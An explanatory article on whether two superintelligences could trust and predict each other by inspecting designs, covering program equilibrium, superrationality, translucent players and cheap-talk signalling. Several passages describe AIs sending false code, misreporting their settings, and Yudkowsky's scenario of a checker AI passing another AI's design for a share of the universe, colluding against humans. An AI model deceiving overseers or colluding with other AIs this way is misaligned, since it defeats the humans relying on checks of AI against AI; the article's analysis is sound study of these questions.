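# Mutual transparency between superintelligences: how far one agent can trust and predict another from its design

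## Two agents, one decision, and an account neither has reason to believe

Mutual transparency means that each of two agents can examine the other's true design before acting. Game theorists and computer scientists study it because another party could in principle read all of a computer program's inner workings, unlike a person's. In one much-debated case, two superintelligences, agents far more capable than any human at almost every intellectual task, must decide whether to cooperate, and each offers the other an account of how it works. Whether they could trust those accounts also matters in practice, because some people hope to keep powerful AI systems in check by setting one against another.

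An agent's design is everything that determines how it computes its actions, whether program text, learned weights (the numbers that training sets inside a neural network), or both. A self-description is what an agent says or shows about its own design, goals or intentions. The two can differ. For example, an agent can show a complete, working file of code that is actually the design of some other agent.

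Suppose two superintelligences meet only once. One wants to find as many prime numbers as it can, and the other wants to cover sea floors with coral. The prime-seeker controls a warm, shallow sea, which it uses a little for cooling. The coral-grower controls a field of processors, which it uses a little for forecasting tides. Each would lose 1 unit of its own goal by giving up what it holds and gain 3 by receiving what the other holds. At a fixed moment, each hands over its property or keeps it. Neither can reverse its decision, and no court will enforce a bargain.

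Before that moment, each sends the other a file that it says is its own design. Both files describe an agent that gives up its property to a partner that will do the same. But an agent that meant to keep everything would also have good reason to send such a file.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Game theorists call this situation a Prisoner's Dilemma. Handing over is "cooperating" and keeping is "defecting". An agent that gives and receives ends up with 3 − 1 = 2, and the payoffs for the other combinations are calculated the same way. The first number in each cell is the prime-seeker's payoff and the second is the coral-grower's.

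| | Coral-grower cooperates | Coral-grower defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Prime-seeker cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Prime-seeker defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025) defines the game by the order of these four payoffs: the lone defector does best, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection and, last, the lone cooperator. In the familiar story, a prosecutor separately offers two prisoners a deal for confessing. The mathematician Albert Tucker invented it to explain a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had devised at the RAND Corporation. The entry also describes a simple exchange between two people who each own a cap the other would prefer. The trade of sea for processors is an exchange of that kind.

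If the coral-grower gives up its processors, the prime-seeker gets 3 by keeping the sea and 2 by giving it up. If the coral-grower keeps its processors, the prime-seeker gets 0 by keeping the sea and −1 by giving it up. Keeping the sea is better by 1 in both cases, so in game theorists' terms, defection strictly dominates cooperation. Estimating the odds does not help. If the prime-seeker thinks the coral-grower will cooperate with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 2*p* − (1 − *p*), or 3*p* − 1, and defecting is worth 3*p*, which is 1 more for any *p*. The coral-grower can do the same calculation, so both defect and get 0, when each could have had 2 by cooperating.

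As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this argument requires each player to know only its own payoffs. An honest account of the other side's goals therefore doesn't change the conclusion. Even if the coral-grower proved that it cares only about coral, the prime-seeker would still do better to keep the sea. But the argument assumes that *p* stays the same whichever move the prime-seeker makes. If the coral-grower's choice depended on the prime-seeker's, the two sums would contain different probabilities and the gap of 1 would no longer be guaranteed.

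Such links are common among people, and they make the dilemma look milder than it is. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), complained that the prison story asks its audience to imagine caring nothing for an accomplice, which most people cannot really do. His "true" Prisoner's Dilemma sets humanity against a paperclip maximiser, an artificial agent whose only aim is to increase the number of paperclips in existence. In his example, four billion people have a fatal disease. The only substance that can cure them can also be made into paperclips, and humanity and the maximiser can obtain it only by working together. If both cooperate, two billion people live and the maximiser gains two paperclips. If only the humans defect, three billion people live and the maximiser gains no paperclips. If only the maximiser defects, nobody is saved and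 it gains three paperclips. If both defect, one billion people live and the maximiser gains one paperclip.

Here most readers prefer to defect while the other side cooperates, and sympathy for the maximiser does not hold them back. The parties have never met before and will never meet again, so neither reputation nor repetition gives them a reason to cooperate. Repetition matters because it lets a player reward or punish what the other did earlier. In 1950 Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a hundred rounds, and the pair did not defect throughout. John Nash, who commented on a draft of their report, replied that this did not show defection to be irrational in a single round. Yudkowsky never recommended defecting, and when readers of his example thought he had, he answered that he had not said he would defect.

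### Inspection as a way out

Anatol Rapoport argued in the 1960s that mutual knowledge of rationality should be enough to connect the two choices, because two rational agents looking at the same table will reach the same answer, and both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. But the prime-seeker has no grounds for thinking that the coral-grower reasons as it does. If the prime-seeker gives up the sea and the coral-grower keeps its processors, the coral-grower gets its best possible result, and it is hard to call that choice a mistake. The prime-seeker can't learn whether the coral-grower's choice really follows its own without looking at how the coral-grower chooses.

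In the podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (AXRP, 2026), Oesterheld, who researches the subject, describes a version of mutual inspection in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before it picks a move. The program may check whether the other one looks cooperative. The rules also allow it to cooperate only if the other program's fifth character is an "a", although nobody has a reason to do this.

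When one agent can read another's design, the design itself affects the payoffs. Suppose that the coral-grower reads accurately and cooperates only with an agent that it expects to cooperate in return. A prime-seeker built to keep the sea will get 0, because the coral-grower will keep its processors, while one built to reciprocate can get 2. The payoff of 3 was available only against a partner that could not read the prime-seeker's design. *AI cooperation in practice*, an early post on the discussion forum LessWrong, implemented a rule of this sort from Yudkowsky as a pair of programs that hold each other's source code.

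None of this guarantees cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that letting players adopt conditional strategies creates a larger game, and that in some of these larger games mutual defection is again the only equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. The example above also assumed that the coral-grower reads accurately.

### The Hotz–Yudkowsky disagreement

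In August 2023 Yudkowsky debated George Hotz, an engineer famous for hacking several computing systems. They disagreed most sharply over whether superintelligent AIs could cooperate with each other in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Yudkowsky thought they could.

Yudkowsky gives his reasons in *AGI Ruin*, a long list of ways he expects attempts to control advanced AI to fail. Sufficiently intelligent agents, he writes, will be able to coordinate by reasoning about one another's code, or about probability distributions over that code when they are unsure of it. Humans cannot join in because they cannot reason reliably about such code. In his example, an AI that secretly wants staples designs a nanotechnological system, and humans tell a second AI, which secretly wants paperclips, to check the design. Even if the designer cannot work out what the checker wants, it could commit to sharing half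 the universe with any checker that lets the design through. If the checker can verify that commitment, it has a reason to pass the design. If there were twenty superintelligences in the world, Yudkowsky expects they would cooperate with each other and leave humanity out.

The next day, Hotz, blogging as geohot (2023), wrote in *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* that he was 99% sure this is impossible for two complex systems in the real world with limits on their time. He argued that the payoffs reward deception, since each side does best by persuading the other to cooperate and then defecting. He knew of MIRI's work on "modal agents", a restricted class of programs that decide by proving things about each other, and accepted that they could cooperate. But he saw no way to extend the result to programs in general, let alone to practical AI systems, which he expects to remain inscrutable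 matrices more or less forever. He also objected to the setting, because source code is the last thing he would show someone he was negotiating with.

Both positions are forecasts. *AGI Ruin* asserts that superintelligences will be able to read and verify each other's commitments but does not show how, while Hotz's 99% rests on his sense of what engineers and their machines can do. The two disagree less than it seems about the systems of their own day. Yudkowsky writes in the same list that nobody has any idea what is going on inside present neural networks, and that an AI that understands its situation can choose its visible behaviour to deceive an observer. But he disputes that a superintelligent observer would be as helpless as a human one.

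The argument continued in the comments on *George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky AI Safety Debate*, a LessWrong post that summarises the exchange and credits Hotz with the further objection that agents that share source code have an incentive to send false code. One commenter thought the problems of secrecy and unreadable minds were easy to solve. Without revealing themselves, the agents could each write a separate negotiating program, simple enough for the other's negotiator to reason about, and the two negotiators could meet in a closed arena that released only their verdict. Another commenter asked what would make the agents respect the verdict, since a superintelligence could send a negotiator that had no information about its owner's real aims, collect whatever concessions the negotiator won, and defect later. The first commenter replied that he was assuming a legitimate negotiation, not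 arguing that one was achievable.

The remedy answers the two objections it was aimed at. But a readable negotiator is useful only if it binds its owner, and checking whether it does brings us back to examining the owner.

### Four questions

People who say that inspection works and people who say that deception defeats it are often answering different questions. There are at least four such questions, and an agent in the prime-seeker's position needs an answer to all of them.

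The prime-seeker has a file describing the coral-grower, but it also needs to know whether the file is true of the machine, running somewhere else, that will decide about the processors. Questioning the coral-grower about details of the file may not help. One of the LessWrong commenters imagined an agent that claims to be a copy of a known model and answers questions about particular weights in it. Correct answers would show that the agent has access to those weights, but it could still be running something different. It could also run those weights and misreport settings such as the temperature, which controls how random its outputs are. The same commenter believed that suitable hardware could solve this problem, provided that humans or another third party had supplied it beforehand.

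An agent can send an accurate file describing its design and later rewrite itself so that the file is no longer true. The trade of sea for processors leaves little time for this, because both sides act at the same moment and then owe each other nothing, but a promise to share half the universe has to hold for as long as the sharing lasts. Hotz pictured ten superintelligences that unite against humanity and swear never to betray each other. Nine of them then turn on the tenth, and so on down, even though all of them could have been sincere when they swore.

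An agent can know that another's design is accurate and will not change, and still not know what the other will do. Marcellino, in *Joey Marcellino's Shortform*, worries that the "source code" of a superintelligence will probably be a neural network that formal methods cannot handle, so it is unclear that anyone could do the necessary reasoning with a feasible amount of computation. A reply there says only that this may not hold for superintelligences far into a period of rapid self-improvement. *A Common Sense Case for Mutually Misaligned AGIs Allying* argues more confidently that such agents would solve the alignment problem for themselves and could then specify their own values formally, even if they had started out as arrays of floating-point numbers. But this would not be enough in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where defection dominates even between agents that know each other's values perfectly.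 The prime-seeker also has to know how the coral-grower gets from its values to a choice, and whether that choice depends on what the prime-seeker chooses.

Hotz doubts that practical agents could prove anything of the kind about each other, and he may be right. But Yudkowsky's phrase about probability distributions over code implies a standard weaker than proof. With the standard payoffs, an agent does 2 better than under mutual defection if both cooperate, and 1 worse if it cooperates and the other defects. Cooperating can therefore be worthwhile despite some doubt, provided that the other agent's choice really does depend on one's own. How much doubt is acceptable depends on how often an inspector would mistake a defector for a cooperator, and on how hard the defector has tried to look like one.

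## What it means to know what another agent will do

An observer who claims to know what the coral-grower will do may know its goal, its design, the rule by which it responds to each possible opponent, the act it will perform, or a probability for that act. The observer can know one of these without the others, and they do not all support the same decision about the sea.

### Knowing the goal

Yudkowsky writes in *Belief in Intelligence* that he does not know what moves the chess champion Garry Kasparov would make in a game. If he had to guess, he would name whichever move looked best to him, and he would name the same move for a lesser grandmaster. His belief that Kasparov is the stronger player is therefore a belief about who will win, and it gives him almost no information about particular moves.

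*Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, develops the point. It is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, whose editor rejected his story about a human with amplified intelligence because nobody could write it. The entry's main example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's exact moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making them. To build a player better than themselves, its programmers had to give up predicting its exact moves, but they still knew that it would try to win. As a player gets stronger, an observer becomes less sure of its next move and more sure of how the game will end.

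An observer can assign a probability to every possible move and still not capture everything there is to know about a player. Arbital shows this with an imaginary opponent, RandomBlue, which draws each move at random from the probabilities the observer gave for Deep Blue. On any single turn, the observer assigns the same probabilities to both players' moves. If RandomBlue makes a move that the observer thought unlikely, it has probably blundered. But if Deep Blue makes the same move, the observer should expect to do worse than before, because Deep Blue has probably found something good that the observer missed.

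In chess, one side's win is the other's loss, so if one player is much stronger, its goal is a good guide to the result. Goals are a poorer guide in the trade of sea for processors if the two agents are equally capable, because they can't both get what they want most. The coral-grower's best result is 3, which it gets only if the prime-seeker gives up the sea for nothing. The prime-seeker's best result is the reverse.

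Arbital also allows an exception for very simple, closed domains, where an observer may already know the best move and so can predict even a superhuman player. The Prisoner's Dilemma is simple, with only two moves, but people disagree about which is best, so an observer who knows that the coral-grower wants coral and will choose well still can't predict which move it will choose.

### Knowing the design

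Suppose that the coral-grower's design consists of these three lines:

```
count the prime numbers below 10^100
if the count is even, cooperate
otherwise, defect
```

The prime-seeker can read the whole program. The program has no random step and uses no hidden information, so its output is already settled. But nobody knows whether the count is even. A computer that tested the numbers one at a time would need far longer than the universe has existed, and the shortcuts that mathematicians have found are also much too slow for a number this large. An agent devoted to primes might have a better method, but the program could then use a larger number.

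Doubt of this kind, about what follows from facts one already has, is called logical uncertainty. A person who is unsure how a coin landed can look at it, but a person who is unsure about the count of primes can only calculate further. Standard probability theory excludes such doubt because it assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Real reasoners do not, and Arbital attributes the difference between Deep Blue and RandomBlue to this. The observer has a probability for each move in each position but lacks the computing power to follow those probabilities through to the end of the game.

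In some cases more calculation would not help either. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) represent agents as formulas of arithmetic. An agent cooperates with an opponent if its formula is true of that opponent. They note that it is easy to write an agent whose choice is undecidable, meaning that none of the formal systems they use can prove that it cooperates or prove that it defects. They set such agents aside because they are interested in agents that always reach an answer in finite time.

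Still, the prime-seeker can see from the three lines, without running them, that the program never examines its opponent. Whatever the count turns out to be, the coral-grower will do the same thing whether the prime-seeker gives up the sea or keeps it. Keeping it is therefore better by 1, and the prime-seeker can work this out without knowing what the coral-grower will do.

### Knowing the rule, the act or a probability

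A response rule specifies what an agent does against each opponent it might meet. The prime-counting program has a very simple rule because it treats all opponents alike. Other agents act differently depending on the opponent. From the prime-seeker's point of view, the coral-grower's choice could be related to its own in four ways. With the standard payoffs, the prime-seeker would get the following in each case.

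| What the coral-grower does | If the prime-seeker cooperates | If the prime-seeker defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates in either case | 2 | 3 |
| Defects in either case | −1 | 0 |
| Makes the same choice as the prime-seeker | 2 | 0 |
| Makes the opposite choice | −1 | 3 |

Cooperation is the prime-seeker's better choice only when the coral-grower makes the same choice. The prime-seeker might predict "it will cooperate" or "it will cooperate if and only if I do". If the prime-seeker cooperates, it gets 2 under either prediction, and someone watching the trade couldn't tell which was correct. If it had kept the sea instead, it would have gained 3 under the first prediction and 0 under the second.

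Both agents move at once, so the coral-grower must choose without seeing what the prime-seeker does. It has to predict the prime-seeker's choice, which it could do from the prime-seeker's design. A conditional cooperator cooperates when it predicts that the other agent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. Its choice matches the other agent's if its predictions are always right, but if it predicts wrongly, it may cooperate with a defector. If it cannot reach a prediction, it defects, so an agent that wants its cooperation has a reason to be easy to predict.

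When two conditional cooperators meet, each one's choice depends on its prediction of what the other will do. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit the definition, although logicians have proved that one precise version of such an agent cooperates with a copy of itself.

A conditional cooperator does not check why the other agent will cooperate, so it also cooperates with an agent that cooperates with everyone, and gets a payoff of 2 when it could have had 3 by defecting. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, regard this as a waste, and defend defecting in such cases with a joke about the common cold. A person with a cold can stay at home or go out and infect others. The virus could mutate and put the person in hospital, where it would have a small chance of starting an outbreak, but it almost certainly will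 not. Formally, the two are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the virus is cooperating unconditionally. Nobody thinks the person should repay it by infecting their friends, since the virus would have behaved the same way whatever the person did.

Now suppose the prime-seeker knows for certain that the coral-grower will give up its processors. If this is all it knows, it should keep the sea and take 3. Defenders of defection use the same reasoning to reject the argument that rational players can expect cooperation from each other, but it works only against an agent whose cooperation doesn't depend on what it expects in return. An accurate conditional cooperator would foresee the exploitation and defect. A prime-seeker that would exploit such a partner can therefore never know that the partner will cooperate. Some agents would even act against any prediction they learned about themselves.

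A single probability for the act is ambiguous in the same way. Suppose an outside observer gives the coral-grower a 50% chance of cooperating. The coral-grower may be tossing a fair coin, in which case the prime-seeker can expect 0.5 if it cooperates and 1.5 if it defects. Or the coral-grower may be certain to make the same choice as the prime-seeker, and the observer has no idea what that choice will be. The prime-seeker then gets 2 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. So the prime-seeker needs two probabilities, the chance that the coral-grower cooperates if the prime-seeker cooperates and the chance that it cooperates if the prime-seeker defects.

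### Rapoport's argument and superrationality

If Rapoport is right that mutual knowledge of rationality is enough for cooperation, the prime-seeker would have both of these probabilities without any inspection. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, compares the players to two good students who necessarily get the same answer to the same sum. In his version of the game, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, so if their choices must match, each should cooperate.

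Howard calls this argument unusual and reports that Rapoport did not press it and later preferred a different solution. Howard compares it to the philosopher A. J. Ayer's example of a Calvinist who abstains from sin in order to have been saved. The Calvinist believes that God decided long ago whether to save him, but still acts as if his conduct could make a difference.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter took the argument much further and tested it on his friends. *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery* (Hofstadter, 1983) describes a letter he sent to twenty of them. Each had to choose once, without consulting anyone, whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice would apply in a pairing with each of the other nineteen. Two cooperators would get $3 each and two defectors $1 each, while a defector paired with a cooperator would get $5 and the cooperator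 nothing. Each friend would therefore receive $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

Hofstadter thought the players should all cooperate. Two students who separately divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, although neither influences the other. Similarly, if reasoning alone can settle what to do in the game, every rational player will reach the same answer, so they will either all cooperate or all defect. Each player prefers that they all cooperate, which pays each of them $57 instead of $19.

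Hofstadter maintained that this holds even if the other players' answers are already in sealed envelopes. When someone about to hand in 49 as the answer to the division corrects it to 39, she changes her belief about the numbers in the other envelopes, but she doesn't think the numbers themselves have changed. He called players superrational if they reason this way, depend on one another to do so, depend on one another to depend on it, and so on without end.

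Fourteen of Hofstadter's friends defected and received $43 each, while the six who cooperated received $15 each. Sidney Nagel wanted to cooperate but could find no justification for it, because his choice would not affect anybody else's. Robert Axelrod, whose work had shown how well cooperation does in repeated games, saw no reason to cooperate in a single round. Hofstadter complained that even the cooperators had the wrong reasons. One had tossed a coin, and another didn't want to go on record in an international journal as a defector.

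Hofstadter's friends were intelligent, and his letter told them that they were all about equally bright, but this was not enough to make them reason alike. The result does not show what ideal reasoners would do, and Hofstadter later wished that his letter had stressed the players' rationality. Still, a superrational player has a reason to cooperate only with other superrational players, and the prime-seeker cannot infer from the coral-grower's intelligence that it is superrational. Barasz and colleagues note that decision theorists still dispute whether similar ability is enough.

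The argument also has a gap. If rational players must choose alike, they could both cooperate or both defect. To conclude that they will cooperate, each player has to ask whether the other's choice would differ if its own did. But if defection is the rational choice, a player who imagines cooperating is imagining itself acting irrationally, and knowing that the other is rational no longer implies that the other would cooperate too.

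The game theorist Ken Binmore rejected the assumption of similarity for a different reason. He thought that a rational player must be able to deal with opponents who reason differently, and to exploit those who play badly. In a 1987 passage that Barasz and colleagues quote, he compares a player who relies on the assumption to a bridge expert who usually loses and explains that he would have won if his opponents had played correctly.

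### Howard's self-recognising program

Howard avoided the question of what rationality requires by replacing the players with computer programs. He credits Binmore with suggesting that players might have their Gödel numbers written on their foreheads. A Gödel number is a single number that encodes the full text of a program. In Howard's imaginary tournament, each program receives its opponent's text before it plays.

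Howard's own entry, MIRROR, cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else. It seems to need a copy of its own text for comparison, but that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on. Howard solved this problem with a text in two parts, a set of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. The program checks that the opponent's text begins with the instructions it holds in quotation marks, and that the rest is those same instructions in quotation marks. Howard also wrote a short working version of the test in BASIC.

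Suppose five copies of MIRROR and five programs that always defect each play every other program once. A defector gets 1 from each of its nine games, for a total of 9. A MIRROR gets 2 from each of the other four MIRRORs and 1 from each of the five defectors, for a total of 13. When two MIRRORs play each other, their choices match because their texts are identical, so the match doesn't depend on Rapoport's assumption about rational minds.

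But few pairs of agents will satisfy this condition. If a programmer inserts extra spaces into one line of MIRROR and adjusts the quoted part to fit, the new program will recognise its own copies but defect against the original. Howard suggested comparing only the part of each program that decides how to play the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that agents that otherwise differ could still recognise each other. Even so, the prime-seeker and the coral-grower would need identical procedures for this one decision, and they have no reason to expect that.

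Howard also imagined a "superior" program that runs on a fast computer, can always work out in time how a slower program will play against it, and then makes the same choice. A slow program that meets it should cooperate, even though the dominance argument seems to apply. Howard compared the slow program's position to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a reliable predictor has put a million pounds in a box only if it foresaw that the player would take that box alone. The slow program needs to know only the fast program's rule. The two agents are not alike at all, and the slow one could not predict the fast one by working through its calculations.

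### Gauthier's dispositions and Binmore's criticism

The philosopher David Gauthier proposed in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that people could secure cooperation by changing what kind of agent they are. MacIntosh outlines the argument in two steps in *Two Gauthiers?*. First, it is rational to acquire a disposition to behave morally towards others who share it, because people with this disposition do best in their dealings with one another. Second, it is rational to act on the disposition once one has acquired it. Gauthier called a person with this disposition a constrained maximiser, and a person who seeks the best result on each occasion a straightforward maximiser. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a constrained maximiser behaves much like a conditional cooperator, and two who recognise each other get 2 each.

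They do have to recognise each other. Binmore (2006) writes that game theorists reject the idea that people can reliably signal their dispositions, through involuntary facial expressions or otherwise, and call it the Transparent Disposition Fallacy. He finds the idea in Gauthier's book and in the economist Robert Frank's *Passions within Reason*. Charles Darwin had already considered it at length and, according to Binmore, rejected it for much the same reasons.

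Howard's paper uses an example from biology to show why a face is poor evidence. Biologists have considered a gene that gives its carriers a conspicuous label, such as a green beard, and also makes them generous to others who have it. A mutant with the beard but not the generosity would receive the benefits without returning them. An honest face has the same weakness, since a person can have one without the disposition to cooperate. MIRROR avoids this problem because it recognises the other program by the same text that makes that program cooperate. Binmore's criticism is therefore strong against Gauthier's account of people, but it does not apply directly to agents that can read each other's designs. It would apply again if the coral-grower could show the prime-seeker one design while running another.

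However, the difficulty of seeing dispositions was not Binmore's only reason for rejecting cooperation. He himself suggested letting players exchange their Gödel numbers before a game, and Barasz and colleagues remark that he still considered cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma irrational. To answer him, Gauthier also needs his second step, that an act is rational if it follows from a rational disposition.

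Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, argues against that step. Two people live on a desert island, and each can see the other's dispositions. One becomes someone who always carries out threats, and hopes to enslave the other by regularly threatening to set off a bomb. The other can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats, and does so. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. If it is always rational to act on a disposition that was rational to acquire, the second should refuse, even though he knows that they will both die. Parfit reports that Gauthier once accepted this conclusion and later revised his view.

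Gauthier needs the second step because people can reconsider. A person who has acquired a disposition to cooperate can still ask, when it is time to act, whether to follow it, and the dominance argument will be as persuasive as before. A program that always carries out the rule in its text has no such second decision to make. If the rule is to cooperate with the coral-grower, the program cooperates, whether or not that act would be considered rational on its own. The choice that matters is the earlier one between designs, and the prime-seeker does better with a design that the coral-grower will reward. But this applies only to an agent that cannot change its design between the inspection and the act, because an agent that can rewrite itself can reconsider, as a person can.

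### Translucent players

In the cases so far, one agent sees another's disposition perfectly or not at all. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) studies the cases in between, where players are "translucent", meaning that if one changes its plan, the other may see the change. In their example, two firms must each decide whether to sue the other. A firm receives a small reward *r* for suing and a large penalty *p* for being sued. Each firm must first discuss its decision with its board, and the decision may leak.

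Suppose each firm expects the other to cooperate, but believes that a decision to sue would leak with probability ε and that the other would then sue as well. A firm that cooperates gets 0. A firm that sues gains *r* for certain and loses *p* with probability ε, so its expected payoff is *r* − *p*ε. Cooperation is better if *p*ε is greater than *r*.

The standard payoffs fit this pattern with *r* = 1 and *p* = 3, once 2 is added to every result. If the prime-seeker cooperates, it gets 2. If it plans to keep the sea, it gets 3 when the plan stays secret and 0 when the coral-grower finds out, or 3 − 3ε on average if ε is the chance of a leak. Cooperation is better when ε is above one third. The prime-seeker can therefore have a reason to cooperate without being fully transparent, provided the coral-grower would really respond to a leak. Halpern and Pass add, as an aside, that two countries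 might both benefit from spying on each other.

They suggest that individual people may reason in the same way, since someone who intends to defect may fear that their face or pupil size will reveal their guilt. Capraro and Halpern (2019) use this idea to explain why people in experiments often cooperate when defecting would earn them more money. This explanation is compatible with Binmore's criticism of Gauthier, because a person who fears exposure has a reason to cooperate even if faces reveal very little.

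Halpern and Pass also worked out which choices are consistent with rationality when players can believe such things. They assume that everyone is rational, that each player believes the others would still be rational if that player switched strategies, that each player believes the others believe this, and so on. The result then depends on whether one player's switch would change the others' strategies or beliefs. If it would not, the analysis gives the same answer as ordinary game theory, and both players defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

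Without that premise, the players can rule out far less. They can reject a strategy for certain only if its best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of some other strategy. Halpern and Pass call such a strategy minimax dominated. The players then repeat the test on the strategies that remain. With the standard payoffs, both cooperation and defection survive, because the best result of cooperating is 2 and the worst result of defecting is 0, while the best result of defecting is 3 and the worst result of cooperating is −1.

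Rationality alone therefore does not settle whether Rapoport or his critics are right. The critics must assume that the other player's choice would stay the same if one's own were different, while Rapoport and Hofstadter must assume that it would change to match. Rapoport and Hofstadter try to justify their assumption by the similarity of rational minds. Howard justifies it by identical program texts, Gauthier by dispositions that others can see, and for the firms the justification is the chance of a leak.

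In Halpern and Pass's framework, these premises are beliefs, and even a false belief can justify cooperation. A firm that overestimates the chance of a leak will still cooperate, and it will lose *p* if the other firm has decided to sue regardless. The prime-seeker runs the same risk if it wrongly believes the coral-grower is a conditional cooperator.

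## When an agent's account of itself counts as evidence

The coral-grower's file describes the coral-grower as a conditional cooperator. Whether the prime-seeker can treat this as evidence depends on what other kinds of agent would have sent the same file.

### Cheap talk

Economists use "cheap talk" to mean messages that the sender loses nothing by sending and the receiver cannot check. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied a sender who knows something a receiver does not. The sender sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both.

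Suppose the two agents are planning a joint project, and only the prime-seeker knows how much computing power it needs, on a scale from 0 to 1, with all amounts equally likely. The coral-grower wants to supply exactly that amount, while the prime-seeker would like 0.1 more. If the coral-grower believed exact figures, the prime-seeker would overstate each one by 0.1. But the coral-grower can believe a vaguer report. Suppose the prime-seeker says only whether the need is above or below 0.3, and the coral-grower supplies the middle of that range, either 0.65 or 0.15. If the project needs exactly 0.3, the prime-seeker wants 0.4, which is equally far from both. If the project needs less, the prime-seeker prefers 0.15, and if the project needs more, it prefers 0.65, so the prime-seeker has no reason to lie.

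Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium of their model, the sender divides the range into intervals and reveals only which one contains the truth. They also showed, under further assumptions, that the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more alike. In the example, if the prime-seeker wants 0.25 or more above the true need, no report can be informative in equilibrium. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct one, but the theorem still holds.

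According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, if the sender and receiver have the same interests, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything, but if one side's gain is always the other's loss, talk doesn't affect what either gets.

The Prisoner's Dilemma lies between these extremes, since both agents prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but this shared preference does not make the coral-grower's file informative. If the prime-seeker believes the file and gives up the sea, a coral-grower that cooperates conditionally gets 2 and a deceptive one gets 3. If the prime-seeker is not persuaded, either type gets 0. Both types therefore want the prime-seeker to believe the same thing, and deceivers would copy any wording that worked better for honest agents.

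### Working out what a claim is worth

Suppose that before opening the file, the prime-seeker gives a probability of 0.3 that the coral-grower is a conditional cooperator, and 0.7 that it is a deceiver that will keep its processors whatever happens. Conditional cooperators always claim to be conditional cooperators. Deceivers manage to make the same claim convincingly with probability *m*. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an agent making the claim is honest is

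0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*m*).

| Chance that a deceiver can make the claim (*m*) | Probability that the claimant is honest |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 |

If every deceiver can make the claim, the prime-seeker's estimate should stay at 0.30. If only one in ten can, it should rise to about 0.81, though whether that is high enough to risk the sea also depends on the payoffs. The length and detail of a self-description don't appear in the formula, so even a complete design that runs to millions of lines is no evidence if a deceiver could have copied it from someone else.

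Honest agents may also fail to make their case. If they succeed only half the time and deceivers succeed one time in twenty, the result is still 0.81, because the ratio between the two rates is the same. So a description is informative only to the extent that deceivers find it harder to produce than honest agents do.

Charging a fee for the claim does not necessarily make it harder to fake. An honest conditional cooperator stands to gain 2 from making the claim and a deceiver stands to gain 3, so a fee of 1 would deter neither, and a fee of 2.5 would deter only the honest agent. To separate the two, the claim has to cost honest agents less than 2 and deceivers more than 3.

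*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk, where an agent can lie without penalty, to verifiable disclosure, where an agent can withhold information but cannot lie. In the formula, *m* = 1 corresponds to cheap talk and *m* = 0 to verifiable disclosure.

### Silence as bad news

Now suppose lying is impossible. An inspector whom both sides trust can examine the coral-grower's design and report how reliably it returns cooperation. The coral-grower's only choice is whether to let the inspector in. The prime-seeker thinks the reliability is equally likely to be 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%.

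If agents of every kind refused inspection, the prime-seeker would assume the average, 50%. Agents at 70% and 90% would then do better by accepting. Once they accept, the average among those that refuse falls to 30%, so agents at 50% do better by accepting too. The average then falls to 20%, and agents at 30% accept. Only agents at 10% gain nothing by accepting, so the prime-seeker can infer that any agent that refuses is at 10%.

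Economists call this process unravelling. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, trace it to work that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published in 1981. Under a range of conditions, players who can prove what they know will act as if they had all disclosed everything. If those conditions held for superintelligences, the coral-grower would offer the prime-seeker its design unasked, to avoid looking worse than it is.

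The argument fails if the prime-seeker does not know whether the coral-grower can prove anything. Suppose that half of all agents, whatever their reliability, cannot admit an inspector, so a refusal may be innocent. Agents with 10% and 30% reliability that could accept inspection can then refuse and be mistaken for those that could not, and the prime-seeker should put the average reliability of an agent that refuses at about 41%. A superintelligence made of learned weights might have an excuse of this kind. Whether honest or deceptive, it could say that it is willing to explain itself but that nobody, itself included, can turn its weights into an account that another agent could check.

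Unravelling can also stop early if disclosure has drawbacks for the agent. In the original example, agents at 30% raise the prime-seeker's estimate by ten percentage points when they accept inspection. They will refuse if the drawbacks of inspection outweigh the benefit of those ten points.

### What a true design gives away

Even if proof takes no resources and everyone knows it is available, an honest agent may have reasons to refuse to give it. The inspector in the example reported a single number, but a full design would also show what the agent wants, what it knows and where it is vulnerable.

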